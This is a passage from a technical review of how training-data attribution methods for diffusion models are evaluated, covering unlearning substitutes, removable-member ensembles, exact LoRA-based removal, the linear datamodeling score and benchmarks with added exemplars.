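Some researchers therefore fine-tune an existing model until it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Others build the model from parts, so that they can drop the parts trained on those data. Both methods produce a substitute for the leave-K-out model, and the reliability of a test that uses it depends on how closely the two models match.

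### Fine-tuning in place of retraining

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, estimate the effect of leaving out a whole group of training images, such as a class or an artistic style. They start from the full model and apply machine unlearning, a short round of extra training meant to undo what the model learned from particular data. One part of the objective keeps the network's noise estimates for the remaining images close to those of the full model. The other part does the forgetting. For models without prompts, it takes an image from the unwanted group, adds noise to get $x_t$, and trains the network to output the noise that would explain $x_t$ if it had come from the remaining images $x_r$:

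$$\bar\epsilon(x_t)=\sum_r w_r\,\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The weights $w_r$ come from the formula for a memorizing network. If the unwanted group is horses, this training pulls a noisy horse towards the nearest deer or dog. The complete objective equals, on average, the objective of training on the remaining images alone. The practical version leaves out a correction term and sums over only the nearest neighbours, so its accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

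GUDA's score is the drop in a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the target image. This drop is closely related to the change in loss, and measuring it doesn't involve regenerating the image.

To test the scores on CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues trained ten models from scratch, each with one class left out. For each of 2,048 generated images, they checked whether the class that each method ranked first was also the one that mattered most in the retrained models. A random guess would be right 10 percent of the time.

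| Method | Same top class as retraining | Rank correlation over the ten classes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.265 | 2 h 2 min |
| GUDA with a different forgetting objective | 61.9% | 0.241 | 1 h 33 min |
| DAS | 71.6% | 0.267 | 35 h 24 min |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 | under 1 min |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 0.258 | 30 h 30 min |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 0.030 | 30 h 58 min |
| Retraining | – | – | 207 h 47 min |

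GUDA takes about 1 percent as long as retraining. It leads DAS by 1.1 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so its clear advantage over DAS is speed. The rank correlations are low, so even the best methods mostly fail to reproduce the order that retraining gives for the other classes. Some of this mismatch may be retraining noise. Deleting the trucks probably has little effect on a picture of a frog, in which case the trucks' rank is random. Retraining the models again with new seeds would show how much agreement is possible.

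Agreement is lower for artistic styles. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 styles and tested removing 16 of them with 320 generated images. A model that never trained on a style can still receive a prompt describing it. To remove a style, GUDA therefore trains the network to respond to such a prompt as the full model would respond to the same content in one of the remaining styles. GUDA picked the same top style as the reference models for 45.6 percent of the images, compared with 33.8 percent for CLIP similarity, 4.7 percent for AbU and about 6 percent for a random guess.

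These reference models are a weaker standard than those for CIFAR-10. As in the ArtBench-2 experiment, only the fine-tuning was repeated, this time on the other 59 styles, so the models kept whatever Stable Diffusion had already learned about the missing style. The time saving is also smaller, at about 9 hours instead of 46. The most influential group according to GUDA's models differs from the reference for more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images and more than half of the style images.

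Lin, Lu and colleagues prune the network by deleting its smallest weights, fine-tune it on all the data to restore its quality, and then fine-tune it on a subset of the data groups. This last stage takes 1,000 steps for a model of 20 CIFAR-100 classes and 500 for a model of celebrity faces, compared with 20,000 steps of original training for each. The objective has no forgetting term, so the method relies on the network drifting away from what it learned from the missing groups during those few steps.

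They need many such models because they compute Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. If $F(\theta_S)$ is a measured property of a model trained on the set of groups $S$, the value of group $i$ out of $n$ is

$$\beta_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(F(\theta_{S\cup\{i\}})-F(\theta_S)\big)$$

This is the average gain from adding the group to every possible combination of the others. With 20 groups there are more than a million combinations, so only some are sampled. The property $F$ measures the model's output as a whole, such as its image quality or the demographic diversity of its faces, rather than a single target image.

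To check the scores against retraining, they train models from scratch on 100 held-out subsets of groups and measure how well the summed scores predict the property. They report that the scores predict it better than existing attribution methods do on all three of their datasets. This is good evidence for the scores but weaker evidence for the individual fine-tuned models, because the models' errors may partly cancel when the calculation averages over many subsets.

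### Ensembles with removable members

Fine-tuning can leave traces of the unwanted data. Dai and Gifford (2023), in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, instead use an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the dataset. They avoided approximate unlearning because they had no good reference for judging its accuracy. At every denoising step, the sampler averages the members' noise estimates. To remove a training image, they drop every member that trained on it and regenerate with the same starting noise and the same noise injected at later steps.

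Images are assigned to members so that removing one image never completely removes another. Four members are enough for six images if each image goes to a different pair: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4. Dropping members 1 and 2 removes the first image, and members 3 and 4 still cover the other five. With 22 members and each image assigned to 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible combinations, enough to give every image in a large research dataset its own.

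Dropping members can shift the balance of the training data. In the small example, both remaining members trained on the sixth image, but only one trained on each of the others. Dai and Gifford prove that keeping the balance perfectly even would require as many members as images. Dropping members also shrinks the ensemble, which alone can change the picture.

In their first experiment, Dai and Gifford trained seven ensemble members on seven classes of handwritten digits, so that removing a class meant dropping three members. When they removed the class of the generated digit, the regenerated picture showed a different digit 93 percent of the time. When they removed some other class, which serves as a random-removal control, this still happened 43 percent of the time. That is a high rate for a control, and they could not determine how much of it came from the missing data and how much from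 having only four members left.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, compared the ensembles with retraining. They trained a 16-member ensemble on 384 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They also trained 385 ordinary models, one on all the images and the others each with a different image left out. To limit retraining noise, they kept the initial parameters and data order the same and replaced the missing image with a black one.

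The ensemble and the ordinary models generate different pictures, so the two rankings can't be compared image by image. Instead, Dai and Gifford listed the eight training images whose removal changed each generated picture most, and the eight that looked most like it. The lists had at least one image in common for 272 of 1,024 pictures with the ensemble and for 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Dropping members and retraining therefore give rankings that overlap with visual similarity about equally often. This is indirect evidence that they find the same influential images, because two rankings can overlap equally often with a third and still differ from each other.

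Regenerating a picture for every missing image is slow, so Dai and Gifford use a linear approximation that uses derivatives to predict the effect of dropping members. With it, the lists overlapped for 838 pictures instead of 272. They report that the approximation predicts these effects accurately. However, its top-ranked images look far more like the generated picture than those from the calculation it replaces, so plausible-looking results are a poor reason to trust an approximation.

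Ensembles of this kind can't reproduce the removal tests in the earlier experiments, which delete hundreds or thousands of images for one target. If each member trains on half the data, removing one image leaves about half of the members usable, removing two unrelated images leaves a quarter, and removing four leaves only one or two of 22 on average. An ensemble can remove a larger group only if its builders assigned the whole group to the same members before training, but an attribution method's top 1,000 images aren't known until afterwards.

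### Single images lose influence as the dataset grows

The ensembles are well suited to removing every training image, one at a time. Dai and Gifford used this in 2026 to measure how the influence of single images depends on the size of the dataset. For each generated picture, they recorded the largest change that any one removal could produce and called it the counterfactual radius. They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven datasets. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. This power law accounted for 85 percent of the variation when they measured change by pixel distance and 59 percent when they used CLIP features.

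The decline also appeared when they removed all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. With a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing everything by the painter Robert Campin noticeably changed a generated picture. With another model, trained on 50,000 artworks, the training image closest to the generated picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all his work left the picture largely unchanged.

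Dai and Gifford found that the radius fell as the dataset grew, even when they removed a constant share of the data. They divided MNIST into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, to test whether the radius fell only because a single image makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. They also repeated part of the experiment by retraining 1,282 models from scratch, on 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, and again found a smaller radius for the larger set. Retraining confirms the direction of the effect, but only for datasets at the small end of the size range.

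The radius includes the disturbance from dropping half of the ensemble. This disturbance probably shrinks too, because separately trained diffusion models agree more closely once the dataset is large enough for them to generalize. Part of the measured decline may therefore come from better agreement between members rather than weaker influence of single images. The exact slope is uncertain, but a small radius still means that no single removal changed the picture much.

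With digits made only of black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures stayed the same whichever part of the data was removed. In the 2024 paper, the same experiment divided 59,984 digits into 190 groups, so each removal deleted more than 300 images.

Dai and Gifford also ran something close to a removal test for attribution by visual similarity. They attributed each generated picture to the most similar training image, removed that image, and regenerated the picture. If the new picture was still closest to the removed image, the model had not needed that image to produce it. To correct for changes that any removal causes, they divided the share of pictures where this happened by the share whose attribution stayed the same when a random other image was removed instead. If these shares were 60 and 80 percent, the estimated share of false attributions would be 0.60/0.80, or 75 percent.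 By this measure, false attributions became more common as the training set grew.

They conclude that attributing a picture to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for contemporary models. This conclusion extrapolates from training sets of fewer than 200,000 images to sets of as many as a billion. They also acknowledge that large commercial models occasionally generate near-copies of training images, which are exceptions. The finding is compatible with the successful removal tests on MS-COCO, which removed at least 500 images at a time, but it means those tests can't support causal claims about each removed image.

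### What "exact" removal means

Dropping ensemble members removes an image's influence completely, because none of the remaining members trained on it. But the remaining ensemble is smaller than the one that would exist if the image had never been in the dataset, which would have all 22 members. Under the stricter standard in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026), a removal is exact if, for every prompt and starting noise, the remaining model generates the same image as a model built from scratch without the removed data but with the same procedure, settings and random numbers.

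Their models meet this standard without retraining. They keep a pretrained base model fixed and train one LoRA, a small set of added parameters, for each data source, such as an artist's portfolio. The generator combines them:

$$\theta_S=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_{g\in S} w_g(c)\,\Delta\theta_g$$

Here $S$ is the set of available sources, $\Delta\theta_g$ is the LoRA for source $g$, and $w_g(c)$ is its weight for the prompt $c$. Removing a source means discarding its LoRA and recomputing the weights for the rest.

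Removing a source's component gives exactly the same result as rebuilding the model without that source if three conditions hold. The shared settings must not depend on which sources are present, each component must depend only on its own source's data, and generation must use only the shared settings, the input and the remaining components. Rebuilding would then produce the same components that are already stored and apply the same generation rule to them.

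The conditions are easiest to break when setting the weights. A network trained on all the sources could produce good weights, but it would still be influenced by a source after that source's LoRA was removed. When Murata and colleagues tried such a network, the weights it produced differed from those of a properly rebuilt model in every generation. Their own design rates each source's relevance to the prompt using only that source's data, then turns the ratings into weights with a fixed rule.

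They tested seven ways of combining components that meet the conditions. For each one, all 72 removals produced images bit-identical to those from a model that a separate process assembled from the remaining components. That process loaded the stored LoRAs instead of retraining them, so the experiment tests only the combining step. The claim that retraining would reproduce the LoRAs rests on how they were built.

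Exact removal eliminates retraining noise because the remaining components don't change. In the designs that Murata and colleagues propose, removing a source unrelated to the prompt changed the picture by at most 0.025, measured as a distance between DINOv2 features. By comparison, two pictures generated from different starting noise were 0.17 apart.

Removing only one source at a time can be misleading, even when the result of each removal is exact. In another experiment, they added near-duplicates of two sources that each depicted an invented character. The character stayed in the picture when they removed either member of a pair, and disappeared only when they removed both. Dai and Gifford's measure of false attributions would have the same problem in a dataset with duplicates.

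The guarantee covers only models built from separate components from the start. It doesn't apply to a generator trained on all its data together, such as Wang and colleagues' MS-COCO model. It also doesn't cover the data used to train the base model. In the main experiment, the base model was SDXL, a large text-to-image generator that had produced the training pictures for the four invented artists. Without any LoRA, SDXL already met the criterion for the right artist's style in 29 percent of images. Removing an artist's LoRA therefore shows what that LoRA added, but not where the base model learned a similar style.

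### A removal theorem without a generator

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* contains an exact result about removal of a different kind. CADT summarizes how the network's internal activations respond to a concept during denoising. This gives one list of numbers, a descriptor, for each training image and one for the target image. The theorem concerns how well the training descriptors $z_i$ can reconstruct the target's descriptor $z_q$ in a ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients with strength $\lambda$. Deleting training descriptor $i$ raises the optimal value of the regression objective by exactly

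$$\lambda\,\frac{k_i^2}{1-h_i},\qquad k_i=z_q^\top A^{-1}z_i,\quad h_i=z_i^\top A^{-1}z_i$$

where $A$ is the sum of all the products $z_iz_i^\top$ plus $\lambda$ times the identity matrix.

For example, suppose two training images and the target all have the scalar descriptor 1, and $\lambda=1$. Then $A=3$ and the objective is 1/3. Removing one training descriptor raises the objective to 1/2. The formula correctly gives this increase of 1/6, with $k_i=h_i=1/3$. The calculation does not involve the diffusion model. The model's parameters and the descriptors stay fixed, although retraining without the image would change both.

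The paper states that deleting a descriptor is not equivalent to deleting an image and retraining. One of its separate retraining experiments deletes a whole style from ArtBench-2 and compares the result with a random deletion of the same size. The denoising error on the deleted style rose by 0.0013 for ukiyo-e and 0.0015 for post-impressionism, after subtracting the effect on the other style. This confirms that the generator depends on the style's images, but it doesn't test CADT's ranking. Another experiment tests the ranking by deleting CADT's top-scored images, but it measures shifts in the training path and the final models, not whether a particular target image changes.

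### When the test shares the method's approximation

Of these substitutes, only unlearning could in principle delete an arbitrary list of images from an existing commercial model. But AbU and MUCS already choose training images by unlearning the target image. A test that unlearned the chosen images and measured the loss on the target could therefore confirm their choices simply because both the test and the method use unlearning.

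A small calculation shows why. Let one unlearning step move the parameters by $\eta P\nabla\mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is a symmetric matrix that determines how strongly each parameter responds. Unlearning the target $\hat z$ changes the loss on training image $z_i$ by approximately the left side of this equation, and unlearning $z_i$ changes the loss on the target by approximately the right side:

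$$\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i)^\top P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z)=\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z)^\top P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

The two sides are equal for any symmetric $P$. For small steps, the effects also add up, so the $K$ highest-scored images are necessarily the $K$ whose unlearning raises the target's loss most. The method would beat random deletion even if $P$ were unrelated to the effects of retraining.

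For example, plain gradient ascent, where $P$ is the identity matrix, did no better than random selection in Wang and colleagues' retraining test, but its choices would have passed an unlearning test that used the same small steps.

The published results for these methods avoid this problem. Serrà and colleagues use unlearning to select images but test the selection by retraining from scratch, and Murata and colleagues compare GUDA with retrained models on CIFAR-10. The risk arises when researchers apply the methods to models too large to retrain, because unlearning may then be the only test available.

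Using a different unlearning procedure for the test would break the exact symmetry, but the two procedures could still share errors. The choice of procedure matters, since changing only GUDA's forgetting objective lowered its agreement with retraining from 72.7 to 61.9 percent. Comparing regenerated pictures instead of losses would also help, because the equation above doesn't cover pictures. The most direct safeguard is to try the test first on a model small enough to retrain, and to include plain gradient ascent among the methods. If the test passes gradient ascent on MS-COCO, where retraining has already shown that it does poorly, the test shouldn't be trusted on a larger model.

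## Whether removal tests agree with other ways of scoring attribution

Even with full retraining, a removal test checks only the top of a ranking, so researchers also use other tests. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) uses every image's score. Other tests check whether the top-ranked images share the target's class or style, or whether a method can find a source that the experimenter added to the model.

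### How the linear datamodeling score works

The LDS measures how well a method's scores predict the behaviour of models trained on random parts of the dataset. Zheng and colleagues draw $M$ random subsets $D^1,\dots,D^M$ of equal size, train models on each, and measure an output $F$ on the target image, such as its denoising loss. They then add up the attribution scores of the images in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the sums and the measured outputs:

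$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,\hat z)=\rho\Big(\big\{F(\hat z,\theta^{m})\big\}_{m=1}^{M},\;\Big\{\sum_{z_i\in D^m}\tau(\hat z,z_i)\Big\}_{m=1}^{M}\Big)$$

Here $\theta^m$ is the model trained on $D^m$. A value of 1 means the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation. Papers usually average the score over many target images and report it as a percentage.

Suppose a dataset has six photographs, A to F, and a method gives them the scores 5, 3, 2, 0, −1 and −2 for the red bus. A high score means the photograph helps the model denoise the bus, so training on a subset whose scores have a high sum should lead to a low loss on the bus.

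| Subset | Summed score | Predicted rank | Measured loss | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 8 | 1 | 0.010 | 1 |
| A, C, F | 5 | 2 | 0.012 | 2 |
| B, E, F | 0 | 4 | 0.013 | 3 |
| C, D, E | 1 | 3 | 0.015 | 4 |

The method swaps the last two subsets. With rank differences $d_m$, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$$

Random scores would do at least this well one time in six, so a real evaluation needs many more than four subsets.

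### Random subsets and top sets

The LDS and the removal test vary the training data in very different ways. If the LDS uses random halves of a 50,000-image dataset, each subset will contain about 500 of a method's top 1,000 images, with a standard deviation of only 16. The LDS therefore depends on the effect of having a few dozen more or fewer of these images, while the removal test measures the effect of removing all of them.

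The two tests should agree if the effect of removing images is proportional to the number removed. But suppose the model needs any 100 of the 1,000 bus photographs to generate the bus. Training on 480 of them instead of 520 would change nothing, while removing all 1,000 would change the picture completely. A method that found these photographs would pass the removal test, but finding them would barely raise its LDS.

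The rest of the ranking can also dominate the LDS. Across random subsets that contain a share $\alpha$ of the data, the variance of the summed score is approximately

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_i(\tau_i-\bar\tau)^2$$

where $\tau_i$ is the score of image $i$ and $\bar\tau$ the average score. If the top 1,000 images each score 1, and the other 49,000 are split evenly between 0.2 and −0.2, about two thirds of this variance comes from the 49,000. A removal test with a budget of 1,000 would never delete any of them.

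The LDS also depends on the sizes of the scores. Cubing every score doesn't change which images are in the top 1,000, so the removal test gives the same result, but it can reorder the sums and change the LDS.

The LDS has a practical advantage because its random subsets don't depend on the attribution method. The same trained models can be reused for each new method, which requires only computing its scores and adding them up. Zheng and colleagues train three models per subset and average their outputs to reduce retraining noise. At that rate, 100 subsets would require 300 models, regardless of the number of methods. The removal experiment on MS-COCO required 3,960 models for twelve methods.

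The same bank also works for any number of target images. Zheng and colleagues computed the LDS for 1,000 generated images per dataset but ran their removal test on only 60. They also computed it for 1,000 held-out real images, which a test based on regeneration can't use because there is no starting noise to regenerate them from.

### Where the LDS and removal agree

The table gives LDS percentages from Zheng and colleagues for generated images. The gradient methods used 100 timesteps per image, as in the removal test. ArtBench-2 has two styles and ArtBench-5 has five.

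| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CLIP similarity | 4.0 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| JourneyTRAK | 12.2 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| TRAK | 15.9 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| D-TRAK | 25.7 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 23.9 |

D-TRAK scores higher than TRAK on every dataset, including CelebA, where the gap is 6.8 points. D-TRAK also did better in the removal test on the three datasets where Zheng and colleagues ran it. On CIFAR-2, for example, the median pixel distance was 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK.

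This agreement is stronger evidence than it may seem, because Zheng and colleagues used the LDS to develop D-TRAK. On CIFAR-2, they compared seven functions to differentiate, using up to 1,000 timesteps. The ordinary loss, which TRAK uses, had an LDS of 15.5. The squared size of the network's output scored 23.9, and a version of the loss with theoretically derived weights scored 5.8. They also tried blends of the ordinary loss and the squared output. TRAK's setting had the lowest LDS, and the score rose as the blend moved away from that setting in either direction.

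A method selected in this way might have suited only the LDS. The removal test was a separate check that used different deletions and compared images instead of losses, and D-TRAK still performed better.

The LDS and removal tests also agree on the best method in two studies of newer gradient methods. Lin and colleagues report that DAS had a higher LDS than D-TRAK or TRAK and the largest effect in their removal test. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that K-FAC influence beat earlier methods on both the LDS and retraining without the top-ranked images.

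### Where they disagree

Visual similarity does much worse on the LDS than in removal tests. On CIFAR-10, CLIP similarity has about a tenth of D-TRAK's LDS. In the pooled removal test of Serrà and colleagues on the same dataset, the AUCs were 0.660 for CLIP similarity and 0.702 for D-TRAK, and on MS-COCO the two were level. The experiments used different models, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The discrepancy would also be expected if the images CLIP similarity ranks highest are fairly influential as a group, but its scores for the other images contain little information about influence.

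JourneyTRAK has a lower LDS than TRAK on all four datasets. Zheng and colleagues expected this, because JourneyTRAK was designed for partly denoised images and the LDS here concerns finished ones. In the removal test on MS-COCO, removing the images TRAK selected changed the loss more, but removing those JourneyTRAK selected changed the generated pictures more. The LDS for these methods used the loss as its output, so it agrees with the removal result for loss but not with the one for pictures. Some apparent conflicts between the LDS and removal tests may therefore come from what the experimenter measures rather than from whether the deletions are random or targeted.

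Even the better methods have low absolute scores. An LDS of 25.7 percent is a correlation of 0.257, so D-TRAK's summed scores account for only about 7 percent of the variation in the subsets' ranks. Yet deleting its top 1,000 images clearly changes the generated pictures. A method can apparently be useful for finding the most influential images even if it poorly predicts the effect of an arbitrary half of the data.

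### The case against the LDS

In their 2024 paper on unlearning, Wang and colleagues describe the LDS as an efficient proxy for retraining that assumes attribution scores are additive. They say this assumption doesn't hold for feature matching or for their own method, AbU. The cosine similarity between two images of buses doesn't estimate how much a loss will change, so there is no particular reason the sum of 25,000 such similarities should predict that change.

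Choosing the top $K$ images for a removal test also relies on additivity, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring the result does not, because the retrained model reflects the joint effect of removing all the selected images.

Retraining noise is another difficulty. Let $s^2$ be the variance in the output caused by the choice of subset, $v$ the variance between training runs on the same subset, and $r$ the number of models per subset. Then even perfect scores can have an ordinary linear correlation of at most about

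$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+v/r}}$$

with the measured outputs. If $s^2$ and $v$ are equal, this ceiling is 0.71 with one model per subset and 0.87 with three. Rank correlation behaves similarly.

Noise limits the highest score a method can reach, but this ceiling is the same for all methods evaluated with the same models. Noise is therefore a bigger problem for comparing datasets than for comparing methods. Zheng and colleagues suggest that scores are lower on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-2 because attribution is harder with a larger training set, but a lower ceiling on CIFAR-10 could also explain the difference.

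The choice of output also matters. Lin and colleagues object that two models can have similar losses even though their outputs differ, and this objection would also apply to an LDS based on loss. But the definition of LDS allows any output, so an experimenter could regenerate the target from its saved noise with every model in the bank and use the distance from the original picture as $F$. This would take more sampling but no more training.

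### What the papers cited against it show

Serrà and colleagues reject the LDS more firmly. They write that it has "a large number of issues discouraging its use" and call retraining without the top images the only reliable test for diffusion models. They cite two papers for these issues, but neither supports a conclusion that strong.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, examined an older check on influence estimates in classifiers. In one experiment, they trained small networks on measurements of 150 iris flowers. They removed 40 training examples one at a time, fine-tuned the last layer after each removal, and calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss on a test example. In a similar experiment with larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small network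 on MNIST.

They found two problems with this check. First, rank correlation ignores the size of errors. Two networks both had a correlation of 0.85, but the estimates matched the true changes in loss for only one of them. Second, the MNIST network's loss jumped during fine-tuning, which suggests that the network had left the minimum on which the influence estimate was based. They conclude that the check itself may make influence functions look unreliable.

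The point about rank correlation applies to the LDS, but the point about fine-tuning mostly doesn't, because the LDS uses models trained on large random subsets instead of adjusting an existing model after a single deletion.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the $k$ training examples whose joint removal changes a chosen output most, and proves that fixed scores can fail at this even in linear regression. One reason is that influence functions underestimate the effect of removing an example by a factor of $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is its leverage, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. The error is therefore largest for the most unusual examples. Estimates can correlate well with the true effects overall and still miss the most influential example, which is a good reason not to judge a method's top set by its LDS.

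Interactions cause failures even when the individual effects are exact. If a dataset contains $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$, removing all of them has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is $1.2/0.2=6$, although adding up the individual effects would predict 2. The opposite can also happen. The two examples with the largest individual effects may partly cancel, so that removing both has less effect than removing one.

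Hu and colleagues recalculated the scores after each deletion. In linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network trained on MNIST, this found more influential sets than scoring only once. Doing the same for a diffusion model would require updating the model and its scores hundreds of times for each target image.

In their one paragraph on the LDS, they ask whether a high score means that a method is better or only that it fits the LDS's assumption of additivity. Their proofs make the question reasonable but don't establish that the LDS ranks methods wrongly, because they concern extreme sets, which an LDS experiment almost never draws. The proofs also apply to how removal tests choose images, since the 1,000 images a method ranks highest may not be the most influential set of 1,000.

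Some evidence suggests that additivity works reasonably well for classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues used additive formulas to choose deletions, which usually changed the classification. This required extrapolating from random subsets to targeted removal, the step that critics of the LDS have most reason to doubt. Diffusion models may behave differently, but the agreement among gradient methods suggests that the LDS is at least useful for comparing such methods before a removal test. The LDS can also detect mistakes that a removal test can't, such as a positive score for an image that makes the target less likely.

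### Matching the target's class or style

A simpler test counts how many of the top-ranked images share the target's class or style. It requires no retraining, but its rankings agree poorly with the other results. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* reports the following percentages of matches among the top five images.

| Method | CIFAR-100 superclass | ArtBench-5 style |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 41.4 | 87.2 |
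| D-TRAK | 45.3 | 63.0 |
| DAS | 12.0 | 95.5 |

DAS is far behind D-TRAK on CIFAR-100 and far ahead on ArtBench-5. In the pooled removal tests, DAS is ahead on both CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10. TRAK beats D-TRAK at matching styles on ArtBench-5, but D-TRAK has the higher LDS there. The models and some of the datasets differ, but class matching also measures something other than influence.

An experiment with coloured shapes in the same paper illustrates the difference. A model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles had to generate a red triangle, which was not in its training data. D-TRAK almost always retrieved images of the right colour, but only 1 percent of the images in its top ten had the right shape, compared with 37 percent for DAS. A red circle has the wrong shape but is a plausible source of the triangle's colour, so the shape error doesn't show that it had no influence.

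In another experiment, researchers relabelled some animal photographs as plants before training, then tested whether attribution for generated plants retrieved them. The mislabelled animals made up 35.7 percent of the top five images for D-TRAK and 0.8 percent for DAS. The changed labels don't establish whether these photographs influenced a particular generated plant. Retraining without them would have tested that.

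### Adding a known source

*Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built around sources the researchers added themselves. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on an exemplar, either one photograph of an object or a small set of pictures in one style. The fine-tuning took about six minutes and linked the exemplar to a new word, V\*. They then generated pictures from prompts such as "A tattoo of V\* building". An attribution method passes if it ranks the exemplar above other training images.

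They made more than 18,000 of these customised models and over four million pictures. The main measure is recall at 10, the share of exemplar images that a method ranks in its top ten, among the exemplars and a million images from LAION, the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Random ranking would score about 0.00001. Existing image features scored 0.19 to 0.55 for objects, but only 0.17 to 0.23 for styles. DINO was among the best for objects. The copy detector SSCD did worse than general features, probably because the generated pictures differ too much from the exemplars.

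In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues tested AbU and D-TRAK on 20 of these models, using 400 generated pictures, with 100,000 LAION images as alternatives. For objects, AbU did about as well as the versions of CLIP and DINO fine-tuned for this benchmark in the earlier paper, and for styles it did clearly better. D-TRAK came second for styles but did worse for objects. In the removal tests on MS-COCO, by contrast, AbU and D-TRAK did equally well on loss change, and D-TRAK did better on pixel error. Wang and colleagues suggest that D-TRAK's approximations may be less accurate for larger models.

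Comparing the features before and after fine-tuning tests more directly whether success at the benchmark carries over to removal. Fine-tuning improved both CLIP and DINO on the benchmark, but in the MS-COCO removal test with 4,000 deletions, it raised CLIP's loss change only from 6.4 to 6.9 thousandths, with standard errors of about 0.3, and left DINO's at 8.1. Training the features to find an added exemplar evidently did little to improve how well they identify the images an ordinary model depends on.

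Wang and colleagues found a related limit in the 2023 paper when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of unrelated MS-COCO images. They measured the correlation between how well different features found these images and how well the same features did on the main benchmark. It was 0.85 for one added image, 0.89 for ten and 0.79 for a hundred, but only 0.10 for a thousand. Removal tests usually delete between 500 and 4,000 images, so the benchmark's rankings become unreliable at about that scale.

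Adding an exemplar also differs from removing an ordinary training image. Fine-tuning gives the exemplar far more weight than one image among hundreds of millions normally has, and the prompt refers to it by a special word. The benchmark also treats the exemplar as the only correct answer, although the original training images still contribute to the generated image. If V\* is a tabby cat, a method may be right to rank some of LAION's tabbies highly, but the benchmark counts them as errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as noise in the labels. They also left out object categories for which the customised model didn't reproduce the exemplar faithfully, which probably favours methods based on visual similarity.

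The benchmark's advantage is that it works for models too large to retrain. In 2024, Wang and colleagues called it the only tractable evaluation for large text-to-image models. It could even include a small removal test without retraining from scratch, because the original Stable Diffusion is already the model without the exemplar. An experimenter could generate the picture again with that model, using the same starting noise and leaving V\* out of the prompt. A model fine-tuned on an unrelated exemplar could control for changes that any fine-tuning causes. If the picture stayed nearly the same without the exemplar, the benchmark shouldn't count that exemplar as the picture's source.

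## What a removal effect shows about causes

A removal test is an experiment, so it can support a causal claim about the removed set of images. If training without that set changes what the model generates from the same noise more than training without random sets of the same size does, this supports the claim that the set affects that output more than a typical set of its size.

The claim holds only for one training recipe, because deleting images also changes how often the model sees the others. Liu and colleagues train each CIFAR-10 model for 200,000 updates on 128 images at a time, so the model sees each of the 50,000 images about 512 times. Deleting 16,636 random images for the control raises this to about 767 times for each remaining image. Wang and colleagues instead fix the number of passes through the data, so deleting images shortens training slightly. In both designs, deleting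 random images changes training in nearly the same way as deleting the attributed ones, which keeps the comparison fair, but the effect could differ with a different training length.

The claim also depends on how the experimenter measures change. Murata and colleagues evaluated ten CIFAR-10 models, each retrained without one class, using both the lower bound on log-probability that GUDA uses and a direct numerical estimate of the log-probability. The same class ranked as most influential under both measures for only 68 percent of the 2,048 generated pictures. Some of the disagreement is numerical error in the direct estimate, but none comes from retraining, since the models were the same.

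### One picture and many training runs

Murata and colleagues use "counterfactual" for a comparison between models trained with and without a group of images. They distinguish this from a single-case counterfactual in a structural causal model, a system of equations in which one can change one cause and keep all the other circumstances of that case fixed. The single-case question is whether this particular bus would have appeared if these photographs had been missing and everything else had been the same.

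Suppose 90 of 100 training runs on the full data produce the bus, and 30 of 100 runs without the attributed set still produce it. The set clearly matters, but how many of the 90 buses disappear without it depends on how the results line up when runs with the same random numbers are paired. If all 30 buses produced without the set are in pairs where the full-data run also produced one, 60 of the 90 disappear. If 10 of the 30 are in the pairs where the full-data run produced no bus, 70 disappear. The chance that the set was necessary for one particular bus is therefore between 67 and 78 percent, and more unpaired runs won't narrow that range.

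Liu and colleagues pair their runs by reusing the training seed. But the paired runs still diverge, and there is more than one way to keep everything else the same. A different pairing could give a different result for the same bus image.

### Images in the set that have no effect

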